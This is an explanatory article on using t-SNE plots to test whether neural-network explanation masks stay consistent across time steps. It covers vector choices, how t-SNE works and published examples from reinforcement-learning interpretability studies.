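# Checking whether explanations of neural networks stay consistent over time with t-SNE plots

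## What does it mean for an explanation to be consistent over time?

Explanation methods for neural networks try to show which parts of an input, or of the network's internal activity, matter for a particular output. When a network processes a sequence, such as a video or a game, the method gives a separate explanation at each moment, and users often want to know whether explanations from neighbouring moments are similar. One informal check is to plot what the method highlighted at each moment as a point on a plane, using a technique such as t-SNE that places similar vectors near one another, and see whether points from neighbouring moments lie together. These plots, which we call *consistency plots*, seem to have no standard name or founding paper, though researchers in several fields make very similar ones.

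### A network that works through a sequence

*Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020) describes sequential data as ordered samples with one or many values per time step. A time step is one moment in the sequence, such as a video frame, a sensor reading, a move, or a token (a word or piece of a word). At each time step t, the network computes internal numbers called activations. They form a vector, h_t, in which each position belongs to one unit of the network.

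Suppose an agent, a program trained by reinforcement learning, is crossing a room towards a door. In reinforcement learning, an agent picks an action at each time step and learns to collect as much reward as it can over the whole run (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). This agent's network has 50 hidden units between its camera image and its choice of action. Their values at step 20 form the vector h_20, and at step 21 the network computes 50 new values.

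The activations of real agents of this kind are hard to read. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019), in *DRLViz*, built a visual interface for inspecting one such agent. It walks around walled rooms in a simulator based on the video game Doom and has to collect four items in a fixed order. The agent's memory is a vector of 128 numbers between −1 and 1. At each step the network combines the previous vector with features of the current image to produce the next vector, and a final layer turns that vector into probabilities for five possible movements. An episode can last 525 steps, so a full record of the memory is a grid of 128 rows and 525 columns. Jaunet and colleagues say it remains unclear which of the 128 elements are responsible for the agent's decisions.

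An explanation method is any procedure for answering that question. Suppose that, for the agent in the room, the method highlights 10 of the 50 units at each step. The mask, m_t, is a list of 50 numbers, with a one for each highlighted unit and a zero for every other unit. The highlighted segment is the part of the activations that the mask selects, which here is ten numbers. In other applications, the mask applies to the input instead, and the highlighted segment is a patch of an image or a few words of a text.

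Published methods produce masks in different ways. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the three neurons that contribute most to a simulated moon lander's decision to fire its left engine to explain that decision. The most important neuron is active when the craft is to the right of the landing pad. Shifting the craft to the left switched the neuron off, and the agent fired its main engine instead. Other methods train a second network, an explanation model, to produce the mask. The explainer in *Learning to Explain* (2023) gives every element of the input a weight between 0 and 1. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained small classifiers that take a language model's hidden states and output a mask over its input words or over the hidden states themselves.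 The classifiers are trained to hide as much as possible while keeping the language model's output nearly the same.

An explanation can be a set of weights or a mask of zeros and ones. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) distinguishes attributions, which give every feature an importance value, from selected rationales, which pick out a set of features without giving them values. The usual way to turn an attribution into a selected rationale is to keep the k highest-scoring features, but this cut-off can exaggerate a small change over time. For example, if k is 10 and the tenth and eleventh features have weights of 0.31 and 0.30, a tiny shift can swap them and change the mask, although the weights have hardly moved.

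### Why neighbouring explanations ought to match

At steps 20 and 21 the agent is walking towards the door, and its camera image barely changes between them. If the explanation highlights ten units at step 20 and ten unrelated units at step 21, then either the network uses different units to do the same thing at each step, or the method is producing noise. Noise seems more likely. Two sets of ten units drawn at random from fifty share two units on average, and about 8% of the time they share none. A method that keeps nine of its ten units from step to step is clearly not picking at random, although it may still be picking the wrong units.

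The argument assumes that the network's processing was much the same at both steps, but sometimes it was not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* (2019) analyses a trained agent's hidden state over its first 64 steps and shows a large change at step 21, when the agent first saw the object that identified its task. Many on-off flags in the hidden state flipped, and the agent's behaviour changed with them. An explanation that stayed the same through that step would be suspect. Temporal consistency should therefore mean that explanations change little between neighbouring time steps *when the model's processing changes little*.

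Even in a calm stretch, some units may matter only at certain moments. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) use the term "temporal consistency" for language models and expect it only of high-level features. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for "discussion of plant biology" should stay active throughout, while a feature for plural nouns should switch on only at particular words. Similarly, if the agent in the room were a walking robot, units that encode the direction of the door would matter at every step, while units that time its left and right steps would matter in turn.

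Redundancy is another mostly harmless cause of jumps. De Cao and colleagues describe a toy network that has to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest part of the input that preserves the answer ends with a single 8, although the network must have counted all the 8s and 1s to do the task as well as it does. The choice of which 8 to keep is arbitrary. Similarly, this kind of method could highlight a different group of the agent's units at every step, with each group enough to keep the agent walking. The jumps would then reflect an arbitrary choice among units that do matter, which is a milder fault than highlighting units that don't.

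### Stability, agreement and faithfulness

Temporal consistency describes how similar explanations are across different moments in the same run. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) score it as 1 / (1 + D), where D is the average distance between explanations at adjacent steps. Explanations that never change score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as D increases.

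Consistency over time differs from stability under small input noise, which concerns a single moment. For example, a stable method would still highlight the same ten units after someone added faint static to the camera image at step 20. Sengupta and colleagues measure this stability separately, by averaging over many small random disturbances of the same input. A method can have one property without the other, because successive images from a steady walk differ in smooth ways, unlike copies of an image with static added. It might highlight the same units from step 20 to step 25 but different units when one of those images is slightly disturbed.

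Agreement between explanation methods also concerns a single moment, but it compares two methods. At step 20, for example, one method might highlight units 1 to 10 and another units 6 to 15, so that they share five. Disagreement on this scale is common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns that even methods in close agreement can be wrong together.

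Papers use "consistency" in different senses. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), it means agreement between explanations of different models, with no reference to time. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) uses a sense closer to consistency over time. Its test places the same stretch of data at different positions in a padded window and compares how the saliency method ranks the same data points each time. This imitates a window sliding along a series, but the data being compared stay the same, whereas a consistency plot compares different moments.

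Faithfulness is the property most users ultimately care about. Shanklin and colleagues define it as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input, so a faithful explanation identifies what the output depends on. They discuss two common tests, both from DeYoung and colleagues. A sufficiency test keeps only the highlighted part of the input and measures how far the model's confidence in its original prediction drops, with a small drop counting in the explanation's favour. A comprehensiveness test deletes the highlighted part instead, and a large drop counts in its favour. Both tests can also be run on the agent's hidden units. One can fix the other forty units at typical values and see whether the agent still heads for the door, or overwrite the highlighted ten and see whether it stops doing so. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two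 tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They consider faithfulness a real requirement that leaves some choices open, and they think whoever runs the evaluation has to justify those choices.

An explanation can be perfectly consistent over time and still fail every one of these tests. Suppose the agent's movements depend on units 31 to 40, but the method highlights units 1 to 10 at every step until the agent reaches the door. The masks are identical throughout, so they are perfectly consistent over time. No amount of camera noise changes them, and a second method with the same defect would produce matching masks. Yet overwriting units 1 to 10 doesn't affect the agent's walk, while overwriting units 31 to 40 stops it. Sengupta and colleagues make the same point about an explainer that returns a constant.

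The mistake can be subtler. Units 1 to 10 might hold a running estimate of how far the agent has walked. Their values would change smoothly from step to step, as we would expect of something meaningful, and a plot of them would show a tidy trail. But if the agent never uses that estimate to choose its actions, the explanation is still wrong. A serious evaluation therefore scores faithfulness and stability separately. Saulières describes a benchmark by Xiong and colleagues for explanations of reinforcement-learning agents that reports fidelity (a near-synonym of faithfulness) and stability as different measures.

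### Which units, and what those units are doing

The explanations at steps 20 and 21 can be similar in two ways, and a consistency plot may concern either. The method may have highlighted the same units at both steps, which makes the masks similar, or the highlighted units may have had similar activations, which makes the values similar.

The difference matters when a network uses the same units for different purposes. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a forum post based on a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that collects coloured keys and a gem in a maze. The author placed each of the four objects in turn at the same spot in a simple maze and recorded the activity of the network's channels, which are groups of units that apply one filter across the whole image. The same channels were active for every object, but at different levels.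 In two layers, the activity over time for one object had average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 with the activity for another. A mask that marked those channels could stay the same while the agent's target changed, and only the values would show the change. The sign of a value can matter too. An expert who tried the interface of Jaunet and colleagues found a memory element that was negative until the first item came into view and positive for the rest of the episode.

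Many plots would show masks multiplied by values unit by unit, which keeps the highlighted activations and sets the rest to zero. This product can behave oddly. The table gives squared distances between steps 20 and 21 for the agent in the room, in three invented cases where the highlighted units start at 0.5.

| Change from step 20 to step 21 | Distance between masks | Distance between masked activations |
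|---|---|---|
| Same ten units, each value drifts by 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Ten entirely different units, also at 0.5 | 20 | 5 |
| Same ten units, each value flips to −0.5 | 0 | 10 |

When the selected units stay the same but their values flip, comparing masked activations makes the explanation look less consistent than when the selected units change completely. Both columns are correct, but they measure different things.

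Setting the other units to zero also assumes that a zero carries no information. De Cao and colleagues avoided this assumption in their own method by replacing masked parts with a learned baseline vector. The maze agent shows why this caution is reasonable. Strongly negative activations in its network mark places it has yet to visit, and they rise towards zero once it has collected the object there. When the author forced the activations in three arms of a maze to zero, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. In such a network, a zero in the masked vector could mean either that the unit was not highlighted, or that it was highlighted and its actual value of zero steered the agent.

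## How is the plot made, step by step?

To make a consistency plot, an analyst records a network's activations over several episodes, runs the explanation method at every time step, and turns each highlighted segment into a vector. The analyst then chooses a distance between vectors, projects them onto a plane, colours the points by time, and joins successive steps with lines. It also helps to write down what a consistent plot would look like before viewing the result. Most of the details come from published accounts of closely related plots.

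### Recording activations and running the explanation method

The recording has to preserve the order of events. *Graying the black box* (2016), a study of agents that play Atari games, recorded the last hidden layer for 120,000 game states and numbered the states in the order the agent visited them. *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016) describes such a record as having 120,000 rows, one per state, and 512 columns, one per unit. For a consistency plot, each row also needs an episode number. Otherwise the last step of one episode and the first step of the next would be treated as consecutive, even though the agent has jumped back to its starting position in between.

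Several episodes are better than one because we can then separate the effect of time from the effect of the agent's situation. If the agent from the previous section crosses the room ten times, we can see whether its explanations near the door are similar across runs, as well as from one step to the next.

The plot should sometimes leave out the start of a run, such as when the question is about settled behaviour. *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) studies networks that repeatedly update a grid of cells to hold the shape of a gecko, and its recordings begin only after about 2,000 to 4,000 steps, when the grid has settled into a repeating pattern. An agent crossing a room never settles in this way, so its early steps belong in the plot.

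The explanation method then needs an output to explain at each step. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) explains the action that its Atari-playing networks took at each moment. One could instead explain the same action throughout, such as "move forward", whether or not the agent chose it. If the agent stops walking and turns left at step 30, explaining the chosen action means switching from explaining "move forward" to explaining "turn left", and a jump in the plot at that step may come from the switch.

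Some explanation models process the whole sequence at once. The one in *TimeX++* (2024) takes a complete time series and outputs a probability for every feature at every time step. The algorithm then uses these probabilities to draw a random mask of zeros and ones, and m_t is the part of the mask for step t. Because the draw is random, two identical steps can receive different masks, so plotting the probabilities may be better.

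Other methods are designed to produce smooth explanations. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes Dynamask, a method by Crabbé and van der Schaar that learns a mask over a time series and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring steps. Bhalla and colleagues trained their high-level features to agree at adjacent tokens. A plot of such explanations will look consistent partly because of this training, and its caption should mention that.

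### Turning each highlighted segment into a vector

The choice of vector determines what the plot tests. The simplest option is **the mask alone**. The squared distance between two masks of zeros and ones is the number of positions at which they differ. For the agent in the room, two masks that share nine of their ten units have a squared distance of 2, whereas two masks drawn at random average 16. A plot of masks leaves out the values of the highlighted units.

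If the method produces graded weights, they can go into the vector directly, so that a tiny change near the cut-off no longer flips a zero to a one. Lapuschkin and colleagues used graded weights in the form of heatmaps that give every pixel a relevance score. Their procedure, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and shape, groups similar ones, and optionally displays them with t-SNE. They shrink the heatmaps to speed up the analysis and make it statistically more tractable. Shrinking also helps a consistency plot by blurring small movements, which can otherwise produce large distances. If a highlighted spot one pixel wide follows a ball one pixel to the right, for example, the two full-resolution heatmaps don't overlap, and the distance between them is as large as if the spot had jumped across the screen.

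A second option is **the activations with unselected units set to zero**, which combines the mask with the values. Bhalla and colleagues plotted vectors of roughly this form for the last 20 tokens of each exam question. About 20 of their network's roughly 16,000 features are non-zero at a typical token. As the previous section explained, distances between such vectors mix two kinds of change, and a zero can be a meaningful activation.

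Standardising the activations before applying the mask solves part of the problem. For each unit, the analyst subtracts its average over the whole recording and divides by its standard deviation. Zero is then the unit's average, so hiding a unit replaces its value with a typical one. Standardising also stops a unit that ranges from −10 to 10 from outweighing one that ranges from −1 to 1. But it magnifies the tiny fluctuations of a unit that hardly varies, which may be just noise.

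Dropping the zeros and keeping **the selected values alone**, which would be ten numbers per step for our agent, is usually a mistake. If the mask selects ten units at one step and twelve at the next, the vectors have different lengths and there is no ordinary distance between them. Even when the lengths match, the same position can refer to different units. If the method highlights units 3, 8 and 12 at one step and units 3, 9 and 12 at the next, the second number comes from unit 8 in the first vector and unit 9 in the second. In the extreme case, the method moves from ten units with activations of 0.5 to ten entirely different units that also have activations of 0.5. The two lists of values are then identical, so the plot would show perfect consistency even though the explanation changed completely. The selected values are safe to use only if the mask never changes, and they then give the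 same distances as the activations with zeros.

The last option is **a learned embedding**, in which another network, an encoder, converts each highlighted segment into a fixed-length vector. *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) does this with segments of a time series that an attention mechanism has selected. The same encoder processes every segment, so segments with similar shapes should get similar vectors. This is useful when segments vary in length or the same pattern appears in different places.

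The drawback is that the encoder's training determines what counts as similar. *A Survey on Time-Series Pre-Trained Models* (2023) describes a common training scheme that treats two adjacent pieces of the same series as a matching pair and trains the encoder to give them similar vectors. An encoder trained this way would place neighbouring time steps close together regardless of what the explanation method highlighted. The analyst should also check that the encoder receives only the highlighted segment. If it also receives the rest of the activations, the plot may show how smoothly the network's overall state changes rather than how consistent the explanations are.

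### Choosing a distance

Most projections use Euclidean distance by default. Cosine distance is an alternative that compares only the directions of two vectors, so it doesn't change if every highlighted activation doubles. For masks, one can divide the number of shared units by the number that appear in either mask, which gives 0.82 when two masks of ten units share nine. For graded weights, *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* compares explanations using the Pearson correlation and Kendall's τ, which measures how many swaps of adjacent items it takes to turn one ranking into another. Subtracting any of these similarity scores from 1 gives a distance.

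According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *TSNE*, a widely used Python implementation, has many built-in distances and also accepts a ready-made table of distances between all pairs of points. With such a table, however, the program can't use PCA to choose the starting positions, an option that usually gives a more stable overall layout.

Some published plots of explanations use a less direct distance. SpRAy builds a graph that links similar heatmaps. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses this graph to compute new coordinates for each heatmap, called a spectral embedding, and applies t-SNE or UMAP to those coordinates instead of the heatmaps. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also displays the spectral embedding with t-SNE. This works well for finding groups, but it could mislead in a consistency plot because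 two heatmaps can end up close together when a chain of intermediate heatmaps connects them. An explanation that drifts slowly over 200 steps forms such a chain, so its first and last heatmaps might appear related even if they highlight nothing in common.

### How t-SNE places the points

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced the method as an improvement on an earlier one, stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE). It converts the distances between vectors into affinities, which are numbers that say how strongly two points count as neighbours. It also computes affinities between points on the plane, and it moves those points around until the two sets of affinities match as well as possible.

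**Input affinities.** For each point i, t-SNE centres a bell curve on that point. The affinity of another point j is the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour if it picked in proportion to the height of the curve:

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k≠i exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

Here d_ij is the distance between the two vectors, and the bandwidth σ_i is the width of the curve around point i. For example, suppose point i is step 20 and the only other points are steps 21, 22 and 60, at squared distances of 1, 4 and 25. If the variance σ_i² is 2, the three exponentials are exp(−0.25) = 0.779, exp(−1) = 0.368 and exp(−6.25) = 0.002. Dividing each by their sum, 1.149, gives affinities of about 0.68, 0.32 and 0.002. Step 60 is five times as far away as step 21, but its affinity is about 400 times smaller.

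**Choosing the bandwidth.** Users set σ_i indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which van der Maaten and Hinton describe as a smooth measure of the effective number of neighbours. Perplexity is 2^H, where H = −Σ_j p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the affinities in bits. For each point, the algorithm searches for the bandwidth that produces the chosen perplexity. The table shows how the affinities of step 20 change with the variance.

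| Variance | Affinity to step 21 | Affinity to step 22 | Affinity to step 60 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | below 0.001 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.002 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 2.9 |

A user who asked for a perplexity of 1.9 would therefore get a variance of about 2. Real plots have many more points, and van der Maaten and Hinton give typical perplexities of 5 to 50. In a consistency plot, the perplexity also sets a rough timescale. If the explanation drifts steadily through a single episode, a perplexity of 30 covers about 15 steps on either side of each point, and a perplexity of 5 only two or three.

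Masks of zeros and ones can make the bandwidth search fail. Suppose the agent's mask stays the same for 100 steps. Each of those steps has 99 others at distance zero, which share the affinity equally however narrow the curve is. The perplexity therefore can't fall below 99, and no bandwidth will produce a perplexity of 30 if the user asks for it. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) defines the bandwidth as the one that brings the entropy closest to its target, which covers this case. On the plot, the 100 steps form a blob, and their arrangement within it has no meaning.

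The affinity of j for i generally differs from that of i for j, because the two points have different bandwidths. The algorithm therefore averages the two and divides by the number of points, n, so that all the affinities add up to 1: p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n. This also guarantees that an outlier still has some influence on where its point goes in the plot.

**Output affinities.** On the plane, t-SNE replaces the bell curve with a Student t-distribution, which falls off much more slowly. If y_i and y_j are the positions of two points on the plane, their affinity is

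q_ij = (1 + |y_i − y_j|²)⁻¹ / Σ_k≠l (1 + |y_k − y_l|²)⁻¹

The slower fall-off compensates for the lack of space on a two-dimensional plot. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from each other, but on a plane only three can. If a method tries to reproduce small distances accurately in two dimensions, the points at moderate distances don't have enough space. In SNE, this made clusters crowd together in the middle.

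In the example of step 20, suppose we place step 21 at a distance of 1 on the plane and want the other two points to have the right affinities relative to step 21's. With the t-distribution, step 22 belongs at a distance of 1.8 from step 20 and step 60 at about 28. With the bell curve that SNE uses on the plane, the distances would be only 1.3 and 2.6. A real plot has to compromise between all pairs of points, so it won't match these numbers exactly. The larger distances under the t-distribution are why t-SNE plots tend to have wide gaps, and why the width of a gap is a poor guide to the original distance.

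**The objective.** The algorithm measures the mismatch between the two sets of affinities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, C = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij). A pair with an input affinity of 0.01 and an output affinity of only 0.0001 adds 0.046 to C. If the two numbers are swapped, the direct effect on C is about a hundred times smaller. The swapped pair also increases C indirectly, because the output affinities must add up to 1 and a larger share for this pair leaves less for the others. Overall, separating true neighbours increases C far more than placing points that aren't neighbours side by side.

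**Gradient descent.** Starting from some initial arrangement, the algorithm repeatedly moves each point a small step in the direction that reduces C. The gradient for point i is

4 Σ_j (p_ij − q_ij)(y_i − y_j) / (1 + |y_i − y_j|²)

*On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (Calder, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a balance of attraction and repulsion. Two points move closer together when their input affinity is larger than their output affinity, and further apart when it is smaller. The formula does not include time, so if neighbouring steps end up together, either their vectors were similar or the projection distorted their positions.

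For their own plots, van der Maaten and Hinton started from random positions very close to the centre and ran 1,000 iterations. During the first 50, they multiplied all the input affinities by 4, which they call early exaggeration. The output affinities still have to add up to 1, so they are far too small to match, and the optimisation concentrates on the pairs with the largest input affinities. Points form tight clusters with empty space between them, so the clusters can move past each other into a good overall arrangement. By default, scikit-learn starts from a PCA projection and multiplies the input affinities by 12 for the first 250 iterations. According to its documentation, different starting positions can lead to different results because C has many local minima.

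The original algorithm compares every pair of points, which van der Maaten and Hinton considered infeasible for datasets much larger than about 10,000 points. Scikit-learn's default version saves time by treating distant groups of points as single points. Its documentation strongly recommends reducing very long vectors to around 50 dimensions before running t-SNE, which suppresses some noise and speeds up the calculation. Our agent's vectors already have only 50 numbers, so we can skip this step.

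### PCA and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the vectors vary most and plots each vector by its position along the first two. Every point goes through the same linear formula, so an analyst can fit the formula once and reuse it. The study of gecko-shaped cell patterns fitted its scaling and PCA to the undisturbed pattern, then used them to plot heavily disturbed runs. Standard t-SNE has no such formula, so adding points means running it again, and every point may move. An analyst comparing an explanation with control masks, for example, would have to put both into the same t-SNE run. However, PCA concentrates on keeping dissimilar points far apart, as van der Maaten and Hinton point out, while a consistency plot is mainly about which points are close. Two dimensions may also capture very little of the variation. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) finds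 that the early layers of a language model spread their variance over more dimensions than the later ones, so a PCA plot would leave out more of the variation in an early layer. A PCA plot should therefore include the share of the variance that its two axes capture.

Calder and colleagues place UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) in the same family as t-SNE. It builds one graph of similarities between the original vectors and another between the points on the plane, then moves the points to make the graphs match more closely. It measures the mismatch with a fuzzy cross-entropy instead of the KL divergence. Users set a number of neighbours, which plays a similar role to perplexity, and a minimum distance that controls how tightly points can pack together. Common implementations can also add new points to an existing plot. UMAP is not a neutral check on t-SNE, because both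 methods favour local neighbourhoods over large distances and their plots may agree because they share a distortion.

### Colouring, joining and deciding what to look for

The analyst then colours the points by time step, usually on a gradual scale so that similar colours mean nearby moments. In a consistent run, colours should change smoothly across the plot. The analyst can also draw lines between successive steps, so that a jump shows up as a long line. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (2018), a debugging tool for models that convert one sequence into another, draws a model's hidden states as a continuous path through a t-SNE or similar projection. Long paths are hard to follow, so the tool also offers a row of small pictures, each showing only the region of the plot that contains one step.

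It is better to draw paths through the steps of individual episodes than through averages. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies language models that reason through a series of internal vectors instead of written words. It colours the points by reasoning step and draws paths through the average position at each step. In the t-SNE plot for one model, the points from the earliest step lie in scattered pockets around the edge of a disc, but the average paths zigzag through its dense middle. The average of points around an edge is near the centre, where there may be no early points. In a consistency plot, such a path would show little about whether neighbouring steps of the same episode lie together.

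Before looking at the plot, the analyst should write down what it would look like if the explanations were consistent. For the agent in the room, the analyst might write, "Within each episode, successive steps lie close together while the agent walks towards the door, and any long lines occur when it turns or first sees the door." The analyst should also write down what would count against the explanation, such as long lines during steady walking. Otherwise the analyst can find almost any plot reassuring, by interpreting a smooth trail as continuity and a broken one as a change of strategy.

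The settings also need to be chosen in advance, because a consistency plot often serves as evidence that an explanation can be trusted. Someone who tries six perplexities and five seeds and shows only the tidiest result makes that evidence look stronger than it is. Van der Maaten and Hinton say that picking the best map from several runs is much less of a problem than picking the model that scores best on a test set, because a visualisation is meant to show the structure in the data at hand. Their argument is fair when the plot is used for exploration.

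### What a full report includes

Few captions give enough detail to reproduce a plot. *Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example to follow. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update according to the states of nearby cells. In the simplest version, each cell's next state depends on three cells that can each be 0 or 1, so there are eight possible neighbourhoods. The researchers used t-SNE to show how the network's activations group by neighbourhood at five stages of processing. Their plot isn't a consistency plot, because they didn't apply masks or colour the points by time, but most of the details they report would also apply to one.

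| Item | What Kazemian and colleagues report | What a consistency plot would add |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 6,000 runs, using rules held out from training | Number and length of episodes |
| Points | 6,400 per stage: 800 for each neighbourhood, half for each next value | Which time steps, and any gaps between them |
| Vectors | All 128 activations at one stage | Explanation method, output explained, any smoothing, mask size, type of vector |
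| Preparation | PCA to 50 dimensions | Whether standardisation came before or after the mask |
| Projection | t-SNE with Euclidean distance, perplexity 30, early exaggeration 12, 1,000 iterations | The same settings |
| Start | PCA initialisation, random seed 42 | The same settings, and how many other runs the analyst looked at |
| Display | Coloured by neighbourhood, then by output value; points drawn in shuffled order | Colour by time, lines within episodes, and the picture expected beforehand |

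Shuffling the drawing order keeps late steps from looking more common than they are. When thousands of points overlap, those drawn last cover the others, and in time order those would be the points from late steps.

Naming the software matters because the same setting can have different effects in different programs. Kazemian and colleagues used scikit-learn's automatic learning rate, which controls how far points move at each iteration. For 6,400 points and an exaggeration of 12, scikit-learn's documented formula gives about 133. Several other t-SNE programs define the learning rate differently, so the equivalent setting there would be about 533.

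Their sampling would need to change, however, because a consistency plot needs consecutive steps. Taking equal numbers of points from each neighbourhood keeps rare cases visible but discards most of the steps in between. It would be better to sample whole episodes, or unbroken stretches of them. Kazemian and colleagues also ran t-SNE separately for each of the five stages, so a point's position in one panel can't be compared with its position in another. They describe the plots as qualitative and get their quantitative evidence from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the neighbourhood from the full activations.

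## How have researchers used such plots, and what did they conclude from them?

No published study seems to use a plot of highlighted segments from neighbouring time steps as evidence for an explanation method, but two kinds of published plot are similar. Some researchers plot a network's full activations at successive steps, without a mask, to work out how an agent behaves. Others plot explanations, but with one point for each complete recording instead of one for each moment. Researchers using these similar plots differ greatly in how much they check before drawing a conclusion.

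### Maps of a game-playing agent's activations

According to Jaunet and colleagues, a well-known 2015 paper on the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learns Atari games from screen images, already contained a t-SNE plot. *Graying the black box* turned such plots into a method for working out a DQN's strategy. Each point is one game state, which the researchers coloured by a feature of the game, such as the ball's position, or by the network's estimate of future reward. Clicking on a point shows the game image and a saliency map of the pixels that most affect this estimate. They also made a three-dimensional version with arrows between successive states, much like the lines in a consistency plot.

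In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side, so that the ball gets above the bricks and destroys many of them safely. Three clusters on the map contain the states in which the agent is digging. Once the agent enters these clusters, it stays in them until the tunnel is complete, and every move to the next group of clusters passes through a single point. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned tunnel digging as a separate skill with a definite end. Colouring the map by time also showed that the agent returned many times to states with only a few bricks left, because the ball had settled into a fixed pattern of bounces that hit no bricks.

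In Seaquest, a submarine has to shoot enemies, rescue divers and surface before its oxygen runs out. The t-SNE map separates states in which the agent has picked up a diver from other states. But picking one up doesn't raise the value estimate, so the separation doesn't show that the agent has learned what divers are for. In one state, the saliency map shows that a diver affects the network's estimate, and the agent shoots at the diver as if it were an enemy. A network can evidently represent a distinction clearly enough to form clusters and still use it poorly.

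The researchers also built a simplified model of the agent's play. It groups game states into 15 to 25 clusters and treats each move from one cluster to another as a skill. They formed the clusters from the t-SNE coordinates and the value estimate, so any distortion in the projection carries over into the model. Their clustering algorithm also uses the states just before and after each state, so the clusters are continuous in time partly by design.

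They then compared the chosen model with 10,000 models built from random clusters, none of which scored better. This is a weak test, because random clusters would do badly on at least two of the four scores. One measures how tightly the points in each cluster pack together, which the standard version of their clustering algorithm tries to optimise. Another penalises moves between clusters, and random clusters would break up almost every stretch of play. Clusters made of random but unbroken stretches would have been a harder comparison.

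The researchers also did a more convincing check with new runs. They built the model from 100 runs, then estimated how the agent moved between clusters in the best-scoring and worst-scoring runs. On 60 other runs, they interrupted the agent once it moved between clusters more as it had in the worst runs. The uninterrupted runs scored higher than the full set of 60, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. If the clusters were unrelated to how well the agent was playing, these gains should have been close to zero. The result supports using the clusters to summarize the agent's play, but it doesn't test particular interpretations of them, such as the claim that tunnel digging is a separate skill.

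The plots came before most of these checks. *Visualizing Dynamics*, a companion paper from 2016, reported a clear interpretation of the agent's policy but acknowledged that it still lacked quantitative results for its criteria.

Later studies have interpreted similar plots with less supporting evidence. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines an agent that can reach a goal by a long path or a shortcut. The researchers used UMAP to reduce the activations of the agent's recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next, to two dimensions. They then divided the points into clusters, four in their example. In well-trained agents, the clusters often matched segments of the agent's path, and the two routes often fell into separate clusters. The researchers link these patterns to the agent's "planning".

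However, an agent that moves continuously has nearly the same position and view at successive steps, so we would expect clusters to match path segments whether or not the agent plans. The separation between routes would be more informative if it appeared where the routes still overlap, because the agent's surroundings would then be the same on both.

*Intrinsic Robotic Introspection* (2020) recorded a robot network's hidden activations while the robot approached an object, grasped it and retracted its arm. The researchers trained another network to compress these activations and plotted the result with t-SNE. They acknowledge that the points form no clear groups, but note that the points for approaching merge into those for grasping, which in turn merge into those for retracting. They conclude that the compressed activations capture the order of the behaviours. Separate clusters would presumably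 have counted as a success too, as a sign of distinct internal states, and if so, neither result would be strong evidence.

### An expert reads a cluster

Jaunet and colleagues built an interface for their Doom-playing agent. It includes a t-SNE view in which each dot represents the agent's memory at one time step. Users can draw a loop around a group of dots to see the corresponding steps. Three experts in deep reinforcement learning each explored the interface for about half an hour, and all three rated the t-SNE view the most useful part.

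One expert began by selecting a cluster and found that it was an unbroken run of steps, from the start of the episode until the green armour, the first item the agent has to collect, came into view. The expert interpreted the cluster as one of the agent's objectives, getting the first item. That may be right, but a memory that only recorded whether the green armour had appeared could produce the same cluster without representing any objective.

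The expert's next step shows how unreliable an interpretation based on one episode can be. The expert had interpreted the sign-changing memory element from the first section as a flag meaning "green armour seen". But the element was close to zero at the start of another episode, when the agent had no armour in view. In the first episode, the agent had started with the red armour in view. The expert decided that the element recorded seeing any armour, then added that it also seemed to record having collected the green one. The expert made this correction after looking at more episodes, and nothing in the original cluster would have prompted it.

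Jaunet and colleagues describe the experts' findings from such sessions as hints for forming hypotheses, which researchers can then study outside the interface, for example with statistics.

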